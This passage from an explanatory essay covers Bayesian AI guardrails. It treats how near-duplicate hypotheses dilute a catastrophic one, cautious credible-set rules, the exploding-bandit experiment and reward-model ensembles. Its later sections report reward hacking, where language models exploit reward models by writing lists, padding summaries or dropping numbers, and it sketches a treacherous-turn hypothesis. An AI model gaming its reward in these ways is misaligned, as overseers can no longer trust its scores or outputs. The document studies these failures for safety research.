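Outside data can also replace a direct trial. D'Amour and colleagues note that epidemiologists use measurements of how a virus develops in patients to estimate how long people stay infectious, and surveys of who meets whom to estimate the rate of transmission. Both estimates can narrow the range of forecasts long before the epidemic peaks.

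They also recommend stress tests, which deliberately check behaviour outside the usual data, for every requirement that ordinary testing can't guarantee. But someone has to decide what to vary. Ten conditions with two possible values each have 1,024 combinations, so 3,000 trials would cover each combination about three times. Thirty such conditions have over a billion combinations, and under the rule of three, each combination needs 3,000 safe trials to bound its harm rate at 0.1%.

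An evaluator who knows where the hypotheses disagree needs far fewer tests. If they suspect that a date triggers bad behaviour, they can try every year from 1990 to 2050 with 61 prompts. If the trigger could be any string of ten lowercase letters, trying every possibility would take about 140 trillion prompts.

When a full trial could cause a catastrophe, the test has to use a substitute, and the hypotheses may predict different results for the substitute. Suppose the 5% probability of a burst in frost consists of 4% for brittle steel and 1% for sound steel with brittle welds. If the steel sample survives the cold, brittle steel is ruled out, but the probability of brittle welds rises to 1.04%. A guardrail with a 1% threshold would still stop the engineer from filling the tank.

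## Many near-copies of a benign hypothesis

The brittle-steel hypothesis had a weight of 5% because the engineer gave equal weight to each of the 20 hypotheses on her list. The other 19 all predicted that a full tank would hold in frost. If they differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as how fast the paint fades, she could have written them as one hypothesis. The brittle-steel hypothesis would then have had a weight of 50%.

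Suppose the brittle hypothesis predicts a burst in frost with probability 0.9 and the benign ones predict none. With equal weights, the result depends on how many benign versions she writes down:

| Benign near-copies | Weight of the catastrophic hypothesis | Averaged harm probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45% |
| 9 | 10% | 9% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.9% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.09% |

A guardrail with a 1% threshold blocks the filling in the first two rows and allows it in the last two, although there is no new evidence about the steel. More tests in mild weather wouldn't correct this.

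The engineer can avoid the problem by assigning weight to groups of hypotheses first. She gives half to "holds in frost" and half to "bursts in frost", then divides each half among the hypotheses in that group. With 999 benign copies, each copy gets about 0.05% and the catastrophic hypothesis still gets 50%.

Counting hypotheses is sometimes right, though. Suppose a dealer has 100 tanks, exactly one of them made of brittle steel, and delivers one at random. If the engineer wrote a separate hypothesis for each tank, 99 would be benign and nearly identical, and 1% would be the correct weight for the hypothesis that she received the brittle one. Each of these near-copies stands for a real tank that might have arrived, whereas the fading paint only gives her more ways to describe the same possibility.

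The 50% also reflects how she grouped the hypotheses, not evidence about steel. If she split the benign group into carbon steel and alloy steel and gave all three groups equal weight, the catastrophic hypothesis would have a probability of one third.

Grouping also affects how evidence changes the weights. Suppose each of the 999 benign hypotheses specifies a different hardness for the steel, and a measurement refutes all but nine of them. The brittle hypothesis also specifies a hardness, and it is not refuted. If all the hypotheses started with equal weight, the brittle one now has 10%, as one of the ten that remain. If weight was assigned to groups first, it has 99%, because its group is intact and the benign group has lost 99% of its members.

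That jump is justified if the brittle hypothesis correctly predicted a specific hardness before the engineer measured it. If she filled in the value afterwards, the jump is an artefact. Brittle steel could also have any hardness, so she should have written 999 versions of that hypothesis too. About nine versions in each group would then have matched the measurement, leaving the weight at 50%. Near-copies distort the result when someone writes out the details for only one side.

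### What statisticians call dilution

Statisticians meet the same problem in regression, which predicts one quantity from a weighted sum of others. Suppose the plant's engineers want to explain its monthly leaks using records of wall thickness and readings from ten thermometers hanging side by side. Each model can include or leave out each of these 11 measurements, so there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 models. With equal weights, the model that uses only thickness gets 0.05%, and the models with at least one thermometer together get 99.9%. Each extra thermometer halves the weight of the thickness-only model.

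George (2010), in *Dilution Priors*, gives an example of this kind and calls the effect disturbing if the isolated measurement is the only one that matters. He would group the 2,048 models into four possibilities, each with a 25% prior probability: leaks depend on thickness, on temperature, on both or on neither. He would then spread the 25% for temperature alone over the 1,023 models that include at least one thermometer but not thickness.

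This spreading is what George means by dilution, so for him the word names the remedy. Others use it for the problem. *Scalable Bayesian model averaging through local information propagation* (2014) applies it to what happens when models are redundant. In *Bayesian inference over model-spaces increases the accuracy of model comparison* (2019), "model dilution" means that the posterior weight of every model, including the true one, falls as the list grows. Experimenters must then either leave out models arbitrarily or accept results that are biased towards caution. (A catastrophic hypothesis can also be diluted without any redundancy, as the cracked tank showed.)

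George suggests three ways to build a prior that corrects for near-copies. One is to generate random, imaginary data and give each model a weight equal to its chance of fitting best among models of the same size. Near-copies fit much the same data well, so they split that chance among themselves.

Another approach multiplies a model's weight by a measure of how little its measurements overlap, which is 1 − r² for two measurements with correlation r. This removes nearly all the weight from every model with several thermometers, but models with a single thermometer keep their full weight. The thickness-only model then has about 1/22 of the total weight, or 4.5%, still well short of 25%.

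The last method weights each model by the sum of its distances from all the others. Three equally distant models get a third each. If two of them become identical, each of those two gets a quarter and the third gets half. If one catastrophic hypothesis is at a distance of 1 from each of 999 identical benign ones, its total distance is 999 and each benign one's total is 1. The catastrophic hypothesis therefore gets half the weight, as it does when the engineer forms the groups by hand.

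Whether the method works for a guardrail depends on which predictions the distance compares. One of George's examples is the distance between the probabilities that two models give to the data. If the data come only from mild weather, the brittle hypothesis is at distance zero from the benign ones, so the method treats it as one more copy. To tell them apart, the distance would have to include what the hypotheses predict about frost.

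Forecast accuracy may not be enough to choose a prior. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes how Moser and Hofmarcher compared a uniform prior with two dilution priors on the same data. The three priors predicted about equally well but gave very different probabilities that particular factors belonged in the model. Similarly, a guardrail could forecast everyday events accurately whether its catastrophic hypothesis had a weight of 0.1% or 50%.

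*Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) recommends a different method, stacking, which chooses the weights that make the combined forecast most accurate on data held out from fitting. Adding a duplicate can't improve that forecast, so the paper calls stacking "immune to model duplication". But if all the hypotheses make the same predictions about the available data, every choice of weights gives an equally accurate forecast, and stacking can't determine how much weight the brittle hypothesis should get.

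### Related models in physics and climate science

Near-copies are easy to overlook when each one is a complicated computer program. Everett (2021) gives a hypothetical example in *Quantifying the Quark-Gluon Plasma*, a study of the hot matter produced when heavy nuclei collide. Someone averages ten models without realising that nine make nearly the same physical assumptions. If all ten fit the data equally well, the prediction shared by the nine gets 90% of the weight, "simply because they are more numerous".

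Everett's thesis also contains a milder, real case. It compares four ways of modelling how the fluid turns into particles, and two of them lead to nearly identical estimates of the fluid's viscosity. An equal-weight average of all four would give the estimate those two share half the weight, rather than the third it would get if they counted as one model.

One solution is to treat the variants as values of a single parameter. Everett notes that Bayesian model comparison neither penalises nor rewards a model for a parameter that the data don't constrain. A benign hypothesis with an unknown rate of paint fading has the same weight as one that doesn't include paint, because the probabilities of all the possible rates add up to one. *Bayesian Aggregation* similarly favours a continuous family of models over a long list of weak ones.

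Climate models are harder to merge. Institutes borrow parts from each other, and *ClimateSet* (2023) gives the example of ACCESS-CM2, which uses the same atmospheric model as the HadGEM3 family. The number of runs per model in the shared archive also ranges from one to 97. If someone pooled the runs of a 97-run model and a single-run model without weighting them, the single-run model would count for about 1% of the result.

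Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, criticise the usual practice of giving each model one vote, which they call "model democracy". They propose weights in proportion to

exp(−D_i²/σ_D²) / (1 + sum over other models j of exp(−S_ij²/σ_S²))

Here D_i is the distance between model i and past observations, and S_ij is the distance between models i and j. The constants σ_D and σ_S set how quickly the weights change with these distances. The numerator is larger when the model fits the observations better, and the denominator is larger when the ensemble contains more near-copies of the model.

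Two identical models have S_ij = 0, so the denominator is 2 and each model's weight is halved. If 99 identical models and one very different model fit equally well, the denominators are 99 and 1, and the different model gets 50% of the total weight. The formula also reduces the weight of models that are only partly alike. Two models at a distance of σ_S from each other, and far from all others, each keep 73% of their weight.

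If two teams work independently and both come close to the truth, their models will resemble each other and the formula will penalise them anyway. Knutti and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, but found that their projections of Arctic sea ice changed little with the strength of the similarity penalty.

In *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020) applied a version of the method to 129 runs from 33 models. Their similarity measure, based on maps of average temperature and air pressure, correctly grouped models known to be related. In a high-emissions scenario, the weighting lowered average projected warming by the end of the century from 4.1 °C to 3.7 °C. But Brunner and colleagues attribute the change to the poor fit of some of the hottest models, so it doesn't show that duplicates had distorted the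 unweighted average.

They also mention methods that do the opposite by treating similarity as a sign of robustness and favouring models close to the average. With 99 near-copies and one outlier, such a method would reduce the outlier's weight to below 1%.

Other papers avoid weighting related models. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) selects a subset of models using what is known about their shared components. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes combining the models into a single projection as an unresolved problem. It sets out an alternative in which scientists forecast with several credible models and policymakers accept that any of them may be correct. Under this approach, duplicates can't outweigh a lone model, provided it counts as credible.

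### Copies and the credible set

The cautious rule takes the highest harm probability in the credible set, so a second copy of a hypothesis already in the set doesn't change the answer. Copies can still keep other hypotheses out of the set, because a hypothesis qualifies only if its weight is at least alpha times the combined weight of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it.

Among 100 equally weighted hypotheses, an alpha of 0.05 admits only the first 20, so if the order is random, the catastrophic hypothesis has a one-in-five chance of being included. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a fixed list could be used to break ties, in which case its inclusion depends on its arbitrary position in that list.

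Tiny differences in weight can matter just as much. Suppose the catastrophic hypothesis has 1% less weight than each benign copy, so it always ranks last. At an alpha of 0.05, it is in the set when there are 18 copies but not when there are 19. With 19, the cautious rule reports no danger, while the plain average is still about 4.5%, enough to stop the engineer at a 1% threshold. If the catastrophic hypothesis instead had 1% more weight than each copy, it would rank first and stay in the set even with a million copies.

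This does not contradict the safety theorem, because an alpha of 0.05 is far above the theorem's limit, which is δ times the prior of the true hypothesis. Each added copy lowers that prior, so alpha has to fall with it. With δ at 5%, the limit is 0.025 when there is one benign hypothesis beside the catastrophic one, and 0.00005 when there are 999.

A lower alpha also admits hypotheses unrelated to the copies. A far-fetched hypothesis with a posterior weight of 0.01% is excluded from the set at an alpha of 0.0004 but included at 0.00004, where it can make the guardrail block actions it would otherwise allow. Adding copies of a benign hypothesis can therefore make a guardrail that satisfies the theorem's conditions more restrictive.

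Assigning weight to groups first, then dividing it within each group, prevents this dilution for a lone catastrophic hypothesis, whose prior stays at 50%. But it can backfire when the catastrophic group contains many versions. Suppose one benign hypothesis has 50% of the weight and 999 catastrophic ones share the rest. Each catastrophic hypothesis has about 0.05%, so none qualifies at an alpha of 0.02. The cautious rule then flags no danger, even though the average harm probability is 45%.

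The engineer could instead compare each group's total weight with alpha, and the catastrophic group would then qualify easily. However, the guardrail would also need one harm probability for the whole group, and averaging the members' probabilities would bring dilution back if they disagreed. Each group should therefore contain only hypotheses that make nearly the same prediction about the harm.

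### Short descriptions with many variants

A simplicity prior reduces this dilution because it doesn't weight every hypothesis equally. If each extra bit halves the weight, and specifying one of 1,000 rates of fading takes about ten bits, each detailed benign hypothesis has about a thousandth of the weight of a plain one that leaves out the paint. All 1,000 together then have about the same weight as the plain one. If the brittle hypothesis is as short as the plain benign one, adding the detailed hypotheses lowers its weight from 50% to 34%, compared with 0.1% under equal weights.

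Even this loss disappears if the brittle hypothesis gets the same 1,000 variants. A prior over all possible descriptions would include them automatically, but a list that someone writes by hand may omit them.

The prior helps less when one idea has many short versions and its rival has few. Suppose there are 64 ways to describe ordinary steel, each only two bits longer than the single short description of brittle steel. Each has a quarter of the brittle hypothesis's weight, so together they have 16 times its weight, which leaves the brittle hypothesis with about 6% of the total. Ordinary steel may have so many short descriptions only because the language has more ready-made terms for it, though one could argue that an idea with that many short descriptions is simpler and deserves the extra weight.

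Penalising the size of a model has the same weakness. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* describes a prior by Villa and Lee that falls exponentially as a model gets more complex. In the leaks example, a model that uses only thickness is as complex as a model that uses only one thermometer. If the prior depends only on the number of measurements, the thickness model gets one eleventh of the weight on one-measurement models.

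### Many versions of a catastrophe

Duplication can also exaggerate a danger. An analyst who tries to imagine everything that could go wrong might write 99 hypotheses in which the steel turns brittle, each at a slightly different temperature, and one in which it holds. If each of the 99 gives a 90% probability of a burst at −25 °C and the other gives about 0, equal weights produce an average of 89%. Treating the 99 as one hypothesis lowers the average to 45%. The cautious rule returns 90% in both cases if at least one of the brittle hypotheses is in the credible set.

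However, merging stories that describe different causes would be a mistake. Suppose brittle steel, a bad weld and a stuck valve each have an independent 1% chance of bursting the tank. The chance that at least one of them does is about 3%. An engineer who merged all three into a single hypothesis, "the tank bursts", and gave it a probability of 1% would underestimate the risk by a factor of about three.

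## A bandit experiment comparing averaged and cautious guardrails

Bengio and colleagues compared the plain average with their cautious rules in a small simulated game, the "exploding bandit". The game has exactly 1,024 hypotheses, so nobody has to decide how to list or group them. The program picks the true one at random, so equal weights are correct, as they were for the dealer's 100 tanks.

In machine learning, a bandit is a game modelled on a row of slot machines. An agent pulls one arm at a time and learns from the rewards which arms are best.

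### High rewards cause explosions

At the start of each episode, the program gives each of ten arms a random list of ten zeros and ones, which the agent can see. It also draws a hidden list of the same length, called the reward vector. An arm's average reward is the number of positions in which both its list and the reward vector have a 1. For example, if an arm has 1s in positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the reward vector has 1s in positions 2, 4 and 9, the arm's average reward is 2. Individual rewards vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1.

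Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible reward vectors is a hypothesis. The agent gives them equal weights at first and applies Bayes' rule after every reward. A reward from one arm is also evidence about any other arm that has 1s in the same positions.

The agent chooses arms at random but favours those it expects to give a higher reward. If it expects one arm to give 2 points more than another, it is about 2.7 times as likely to choose the first.

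The bandit explodes if a single reward exceeds a limit E, and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode lasts for up to 25 pulls. The arms that give the highest rewards are therefore also the most likely to cause an explosion. Bengio and colleagues designed this conflict between reward and harm to imitate situations where something a user wants to maximise, such as profit, is at odds with safety.

They set E to a simulated estimate of the average reward that the best of the ten arms can be expected to have. Calculating this over all possible lists gives about 4.1. If that limit applies in every episode, an agent that always pulled the same arm could expect the following results:

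| Average reward of the arm | Chance of explosion per pull | Chance of explosion within 25 pulls | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% | 25 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 36% | 41 |
| 3 | 14% | 97% | 22 |
| 4 | 46% | almost 100% | 9 |
| 5 | 82% | almost 100% | 6 |

Moving from an arm that pays 1 to one that pays 2 raises the agent's expected total despite the added risk. If it moves to an arm that pays more than 2, explosions come so early that it loses more than it gains.

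### The four guardrails

Before each pull, a guardrail forbids every arm whose estimated probability of explosion is above a threshold C. If it forbids all ten, the episode ends. The experiment compared four ways of making the estimate:

- The averaging guardrail uses the averaged harm probability.
- The product guardrail, based on Proposition 3.3, finds the vector with the largest product of weight and harm probability, then uses that vector's harm probability.
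- The cautious guardrail, based on Proposition 4.5, uses the highest harm probability in the credible set.
- The informed guardrail knows the hidden vector and uses the true harm probability. Bengio and colleagues call it the "cheating" guardrail and include it for comparison.

Proposition 3.3 doesn't strictly apply to this game, because the agent's choices affect what it observes. Two different vectors can also predict the same rewards. For example, if positions 3 and 7 have the same entry on every arm, the agent can't distinguish a hidden vector with a 1 only in position 3 from one with a 1 only in position 7.

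### Deaths under the averaging and informed guardrails

Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and recorded the mean reward and deaths (explosions) for each guardrail at several values of the threshold C. Even with the informed guardrail, there were many deaths at C = 0.1, but almost none when C was small enough.

The deaths at C = 0.1 were not due to any uncertainty about the hidden vector. The threshold limits the risk of one pull, and an episode can have 25. Bengio and colleagues calculate that if every pull had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in an episode would be

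1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93%

This is the most the threshold allows, and the actual rate should be well below it. With a limit of 4.1, the informed guardrail at C = 0.1 permits only arms with an average reward of 2 or less, so the chance of an explosion in an episode is at most about 36%. To guarantee a risk below 5% over 25 pulls, C would have to be about 0.002.

The averaging guardrail had no deaths at small thresholds. At larger ones it had many, and it generally earned less than the informed guardrail.

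The averaging guardrail was probably safer at small thresholds partly because it ended some episodes before the agent pulled any arm. Before the first pull, an arm's averaged harm probability depends only on how many 1s its list contains. With a limit of 4.1, the probability is 0.5% for two 1s, 2.4% for three, 7.0% for four and 15% for five. At C = 0.01, the averaging guardrail therefore initially forbids every arm with more than two 1s. In about 57% of episodes, all ten arms have more than two, so the episode ends before the first pull. The informed guardrail would also forbid all ten arms at this threshold, but only in about 20% of episodes.

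The larger thresholds allow mild dilution. An arm with four 1s passes at C = 0.1 because its average explosion probability is 7.0%. But in one episode out of 16, the hidden vector also has 1s in all four of those positions, and the true probability of an explosion is 46%.

However, the 7.0% is exactly right as a credence, because the program draws the hidden vector from the same uniform distribution that the agent uses as its prior. Over many episodes, 7.0% of first pulls on such arms cause an explosion.

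### The cautious rule at different values of alpha

With alpha close to 0, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths and little reward. This happened even at larger thresholds, because the highest estimate in a large credible set tends to be well above the true harm probability.

At the first pull, an alpha below 1/1,024 puts all 1,024 vectors in the credible set. For any arm, the worst vector has a 1 wherever the arm does, so an arm with three 1s gets a harm probability of 14% and one with four gets 46%. At C = 0.1, the cautious guardrail therefore permits only arms with at most two 1s. An averaging guardrail with a tenfold lower threshold, C = 0.01, permits exactly the same arms at this point. At C = 0.01, the cautious guardrail would forbid every arm at the first pull in about 90% of episodes.

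With alpha close to 1, the credible set contains only one vector, so the guardrail rarely rejected anything and deaths were frequent. The extra risk increased the reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 and high alpha the reward began to fall because so many episodes ended early. The table of expected totals has the same turning point, between arms with a reward of 2 and arms with a reward of 3.

At intermediate values of alpha, the cautious guardrail performed much like the averaging one, sometimes doing worse on both deaths and reward and sometimes better on both. This is weak support for the cautious rule, but the average is perfectly calibrated in this game, so there is little error for the cautious rule to correct.

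The arbitrary order of equally weighted hypotheses matters here too. At an alpha of 0.1, only ten of the 1,024 equally weighted vectors qualify before the first pull. If the program listed them in binary counting order, the first ten would each have at most three 1s. Those ten could not predict an average reward above 3 for any arm, so the guardrail would underestimate the most dangerous arms. The first reward doesn't remove all the ties. If it comes from an arm with five 1s, as many as 320 vectors can share the highest weight, and again only ten of them would qualify.

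The product guardrail was about as conservative as the cautious one with a low alpha. At the first pull, all the weights are equal, so the largest product belongs to the vector with the highest harm probability and the two rules give the same estimate. Later, a pessimistic vector can still determine the estimate with very little weight. For example, if the leading vector has 90% of the weight and puts an arm's chance of exploding at 0.1%, a vector that puts the chance at 82% determines the estimate if its weight is above about 0.11%.

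### Where the guarantee says nothing

Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the cautious estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability. They ran another 10,000 episodes in which the agent chose arms uniformly at random, with no guardrail and no deaths.

Proposition 4.5 requires alpha to be smaller than δ times the prior of the true vector v\*, and then holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The guaranteed frequency is therefore

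1 − alpha / P(v\*) = 1 − 1,024 × alpha

This lower bound is positive only if alpha is below 1/1,024, or about 0.00098. At an alpha of 0.1 it is about −101, which is uninformative because a frequency can't be negative. An alpha of 0.0001 guarantees a frequency of about 90%, and guaranteeing 95% requires an alpha of about 0.00005.

At every setting where the theorem guarantees anything in this game, all 1,024 vectors start in the credible set, and any one of them can rule out an arm. The guarantee does not cover the settings where the cautious guardrail was permissive enough to earn much reward.

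For larger alpha, the measured frequency was far above the guaranteed one, but most of the overestimates were for the less dangerous arms. When Bengio and colleagues looked only at arms with a true harm probability of 50%, the rule with a large alpha usually underestimated the danger.

The overall frequency is a poor measure of safety. With a limit of 4.1, a cruder guardrail that always estimated a 10% probability of harm, regardless of the arm or the agent's observations, would overestimate the true probability for about 53% of arms. But it would underestimate it for every arm that pays 3 or more, and those are the most important arms to stop.

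### What the game leaves out

The bandit contains no treacherous hypothesis. Each vector predicts the same average rewards throughout an episode, and a vector under which an arm is likely to explode also predicts high rewards from that arm. Ordinary rewards are therefore evidence about harm, starting with the first pull. For example, if a vector predicts an average reward of 5 from an arm with 1s in positions 1 to 5, a few low rewards from an arm with 1s in positions 1 to 3 are strong evidence against that vector.

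At the start, the game also has no equivalent of the committee's lone dissenter, because any vector that makes an arm very dangerous has many neighbours that make it fairly dangerous. These neighbours keep the average up. For an arm with seven 1s, only one vector in 128 matches all of them, but the arm's averaged harm probability is still 36%. At the first pull, an averaging guardrail with C = 0.1 never permits an arm to which any vector assigns a harm probability above 46%.

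The experiment could be changed slightly to test the guardrails on a treacherous turn. Suppose each vector had a second version that predicted the same rewards for the first 19 pulls but a certain explosion on the 20th, and all the second versions together had 1% of the prior. The first 19 rewards would leave that 1% unchanged. An averaging guardrail with C at 0.1 could permit the 20th pull on a safe-looking arm, because the turn would add only about one percentage point to the average harm probability. If the agent were nearly certain by then which vector was correct, that vector's treacherous version would have nearly 1% of the weight. A cautious guardrail with alpha at 0.005 would include that version and block the pull.

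The true vector is always on the agent's list, so realizability holds by construction. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* adds that the proofs also need a countable set of hypotheses, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the entries of the hidden vector could be any number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, each vector would have a prior of zero, and no alpha above zero could meet the condition of Proposition 4.5.

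Inference is exact as well. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio describes the experiments as toy settings where the Bayesian calculations can be made exactly. A program can easily update 1,024 weights after every pull, but a hidden vector with 30 positions would need about a billion weights, and one with 100 positions about 10³⁰. Bengio and colleagues expect that a neural network's approximation can get closer to the exact answer with more computing power, even when data is limited. The bandit doesn't test how the guardrails perform with an approximate posterior. Bengio and colleagues want the 2026 guardrail's threshold set conservatively to allow for estimation error, but an experiment without that error can't show how large the margin should be.

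The bandit paper appeared in the proceedings of a 2025 conference on uncertainty in AI, and its code is public. Later theoretical work on the same problem has taken other approaches. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* describes an agent that still averages but believes rewards could fall as low as −L, a large negative number, although actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of high rewards, the agent becomes wary of new schemes. If L is 1,000, a hypothesis with a weight of just 0.1% that predicts this loss lowers a scheme's expected reward by 1, as much as the scheme could earn in a single step. The large imagined loss makes up for the small weight, so averaging itself can stop the agent.

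## Ensembles of neural networks: the mean or the most pessimistic member

The bandit game program could update all 1,024 hypothesis weights exactly. In a neural network, each possible setting of the connections is a separate hypothesis, and nobody can compute a weight for every one. A common substitute is a deep ensemble, in which developers train the same network several times from different random starting values and combine the predictions, usually by averaging them.

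The calculation closely resembles a Bayesian average, as *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) notes, but it covers a handful of trained networks instead of all possible ones. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) describes it as replacing the posterior with a few isolated points. With five members, each point has a weight of 20%. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argues that an ensemble can approximate the posterior better than some explicitly Bayesian methods because its members settle on very different solutions. But according to *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025), several members may converge to the same solution, or to solutions with very different posterior probabilities.

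A small ensemble with equal weights, if its members are random draws from the posterior, either overweights an unlikely catastrophic hypothesis or leaves it out. Suppose the hypothesis has a posterior weight of 1% and predicts harm with probability 0.9. The chance that at least one of five members would represent it is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The hypothesis would then have a weight of at least 20% in the ensemble, so the mean harm probability would be at least 18%, and a guardrail with a 1% threshold would block the action. In the other 95% of cases, no member represents the hypothesis, so neither the mean nor the most pessimistic member reflects the harm it predicts. It would take about 300 members to have a 95% chance of including it.

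### Five scores for one answer

Most experiments with ensembles in AI safety use scores rather than harm probabilities. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers, usually after training on people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, or have it write n answers and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-n). Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking or over-optimisation.

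Suppose five reward models score two programs written for the same task. Program A has a security hole that only the fifth model penalises.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Members 1 to 4 | 2.0 each | 0.8 each |
| Member 5 | −3.0 | 0.8 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Lowest score | −3.0 | 0.8 |
| Mean minus half the variance | −1.0 | 0.8 |

The mean selects A, while the other two rules select B. A harsher score from member 5 would not necessarily make the mean select B, because scores have no fixed ceiling and the other members' high scores could offset it. If member 5 gave A −10 and the other four each gave it 4, the mean would be 1.2. With harm probabilities, the other four members can't cancel a warning this way, because none of them can go below zero.

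### The first experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared these three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, which set the starting values of the last layer and the order of the examples. A much larger reward model with 7 billion parameters was used in place of human judges to label the training data and measure the true quality of the final answers. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

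In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers per question, the ensembles raised the true score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still over-optimised, so beyond some point, choosing from more answers made the selected answer worse. The lowest score and the variance penalty avoided this. But the final answers differed little in quality. In one noisy setting, the mean beat single reward models on 57.8% of questions, and the lowest score beat them on 58.3%.

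The gap was wider when the language model trained on the scores. With the smallest reward models, the mean won 50.8% of comparisons against single models, the lowest score won 57.9% and the variance penalty won 59.0%. During training with noisy labels, the variance among the members grew by about 2.5 times under the mean and by 20% under the variance penalty. Coste and colleagues take this as a hint that the language model was exploiting whichever member overrated its answers.

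The argument for using the lowest score resembles the one for the cautious rule. If at least one member doesn't overrate an answer, the lowest score can't overrate it either. The argument assumes that such a member exists for every answer the language model might find.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how different an ensemble's members need to be. They pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each, making 25 per size and task. On ordinary test data, all 25 were about equally accurate. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time in both the summary and dialogue tasks.

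An ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining generally did better than five from a single pretraining run, and both usually beat one reward model. The following table shows how often the selected answer beat an answer from the original language model, according to a still larger reward model. The results are for the largest size, 3 billion parameters, with separate pretraining.

| Scoring rule | Summaries (best of 64) | Dialogue (best of 32) |
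|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Lowest score | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Neither study reports how many good answers the lowest score rejects, but these figures give an idea of how much performance is lost by using it. The lowest score lost on 17 more prompts per thousand than the mean for summaries and 24 more for dialogue. This removed about a third of the ensemble's advantage over a single model for summaries and about two thirds for dialogue. At the smallest size, the lowest score did slightly better than the mean on summaries (72.7% against 72.1%).

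These percentages probably understate the value of caution for a guardrail. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the members, so it may have missed errors they share. A win rate also counts every bad answer equally, whereas a guardrail is meant to stop a few very bad ones.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five kinds of reward hacking that the ensembles did not prevent. In the dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. After training on the mean score of an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately, the language model wrote lists about half the time. In another task, its summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they contained fewer details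 that could be wrong.

In each case, all the members gave these answers high scores. If five reward models all give a bad answer a score of 2.0, the mean and the lowest score are both 2.0 and the variance is zero. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the language model towards answers unlike any in the preference data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way. A hypothesis missing from an approximate posterior creates the same problem.

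Both studies are dated, since they used models with at most a few billion parameters, but later work has found shared errors in much larger ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of benchmark results and 71 on another. Models often chose the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models from two companies all failed six of 46 difficult science questions. Their shared wrong answers were often confident, but the sample is too small for a reliable estimate of how often this happens.

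Common pretraining is one likely cause. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) claims that reward models take on value biases from their pretrained base, and any such bias would affect every reward model built on the same base. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes earlier designs that save computing power by attaching several small scoring layers to one shared network. The experiments with separate pretraining suggest that such designs lose the most useful source of diversity.

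An error shared by every member of an ensemble changes the mean without causing disagreement, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains, so no measure of disagreement can detect it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes measuring how unfamiliar an answer is instead, and subtracting a learned penalty from a single reward model's score when the answer is unlike typical ones. In principle, this could lower the score of an answer that every member of an ensemble would overrate, but it could also penalize an answer that is unfamiliar because it is unusually good.

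*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a model close to its starting point during training on fixed data can increase reward hacking when the model later learns from new answers. This kind of caution differs from using the lowest score, so the result isn't evidence against that rule.

### Between the mean and the minimum

Researchers have disagreed about which rule to use. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) preferred the minimum as simpler and better suited to dealing with uncertainty, while Eisenstein and colleagues found it inferior overall. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean and the minimum are two extremes of one formula:

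effective score = −β × log(average of exp(−score/β))

The result approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero. For program A, the result is 0.78 when β is 10, −1.4 when β is 1 and −2.8 when β is 0.1. Program B gets 0.8 at every β, so it ranks higher at all three settings, though by only 0.02 when β is 10.

The variance penalty approximates this formula when β is large, but can be very inaccurate when β is small. At a β of 0.1, it gives program A a score of −19, although no member's score was below −3.

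The formula also accepts unequal weights, so it could remedy dilution. Suppose a hypothesis with a weight of 1% gives an answer a score of −10 and all the others give it 2. The weighted mean is 1.88, so the warning barely affects it. With β at 1, the formula gives −5.4. Reducing the weight tenfold raises the result by only about 2.3, because the weight enters through its logarithm. A sufficiently severe warning can therefore determine the result despite a low weight, without every mild objection doing so.

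Hahami and colleagues offer the formula as theory and report no experiments. Someone still has to choose β, and no value helps when all the scores are wrong in the same direction. The minimum can do worse than the mean in a small or correlated ensemble, and Hahami and colleagues suggest this is because it uses only one member's score.

### Consensus sampling

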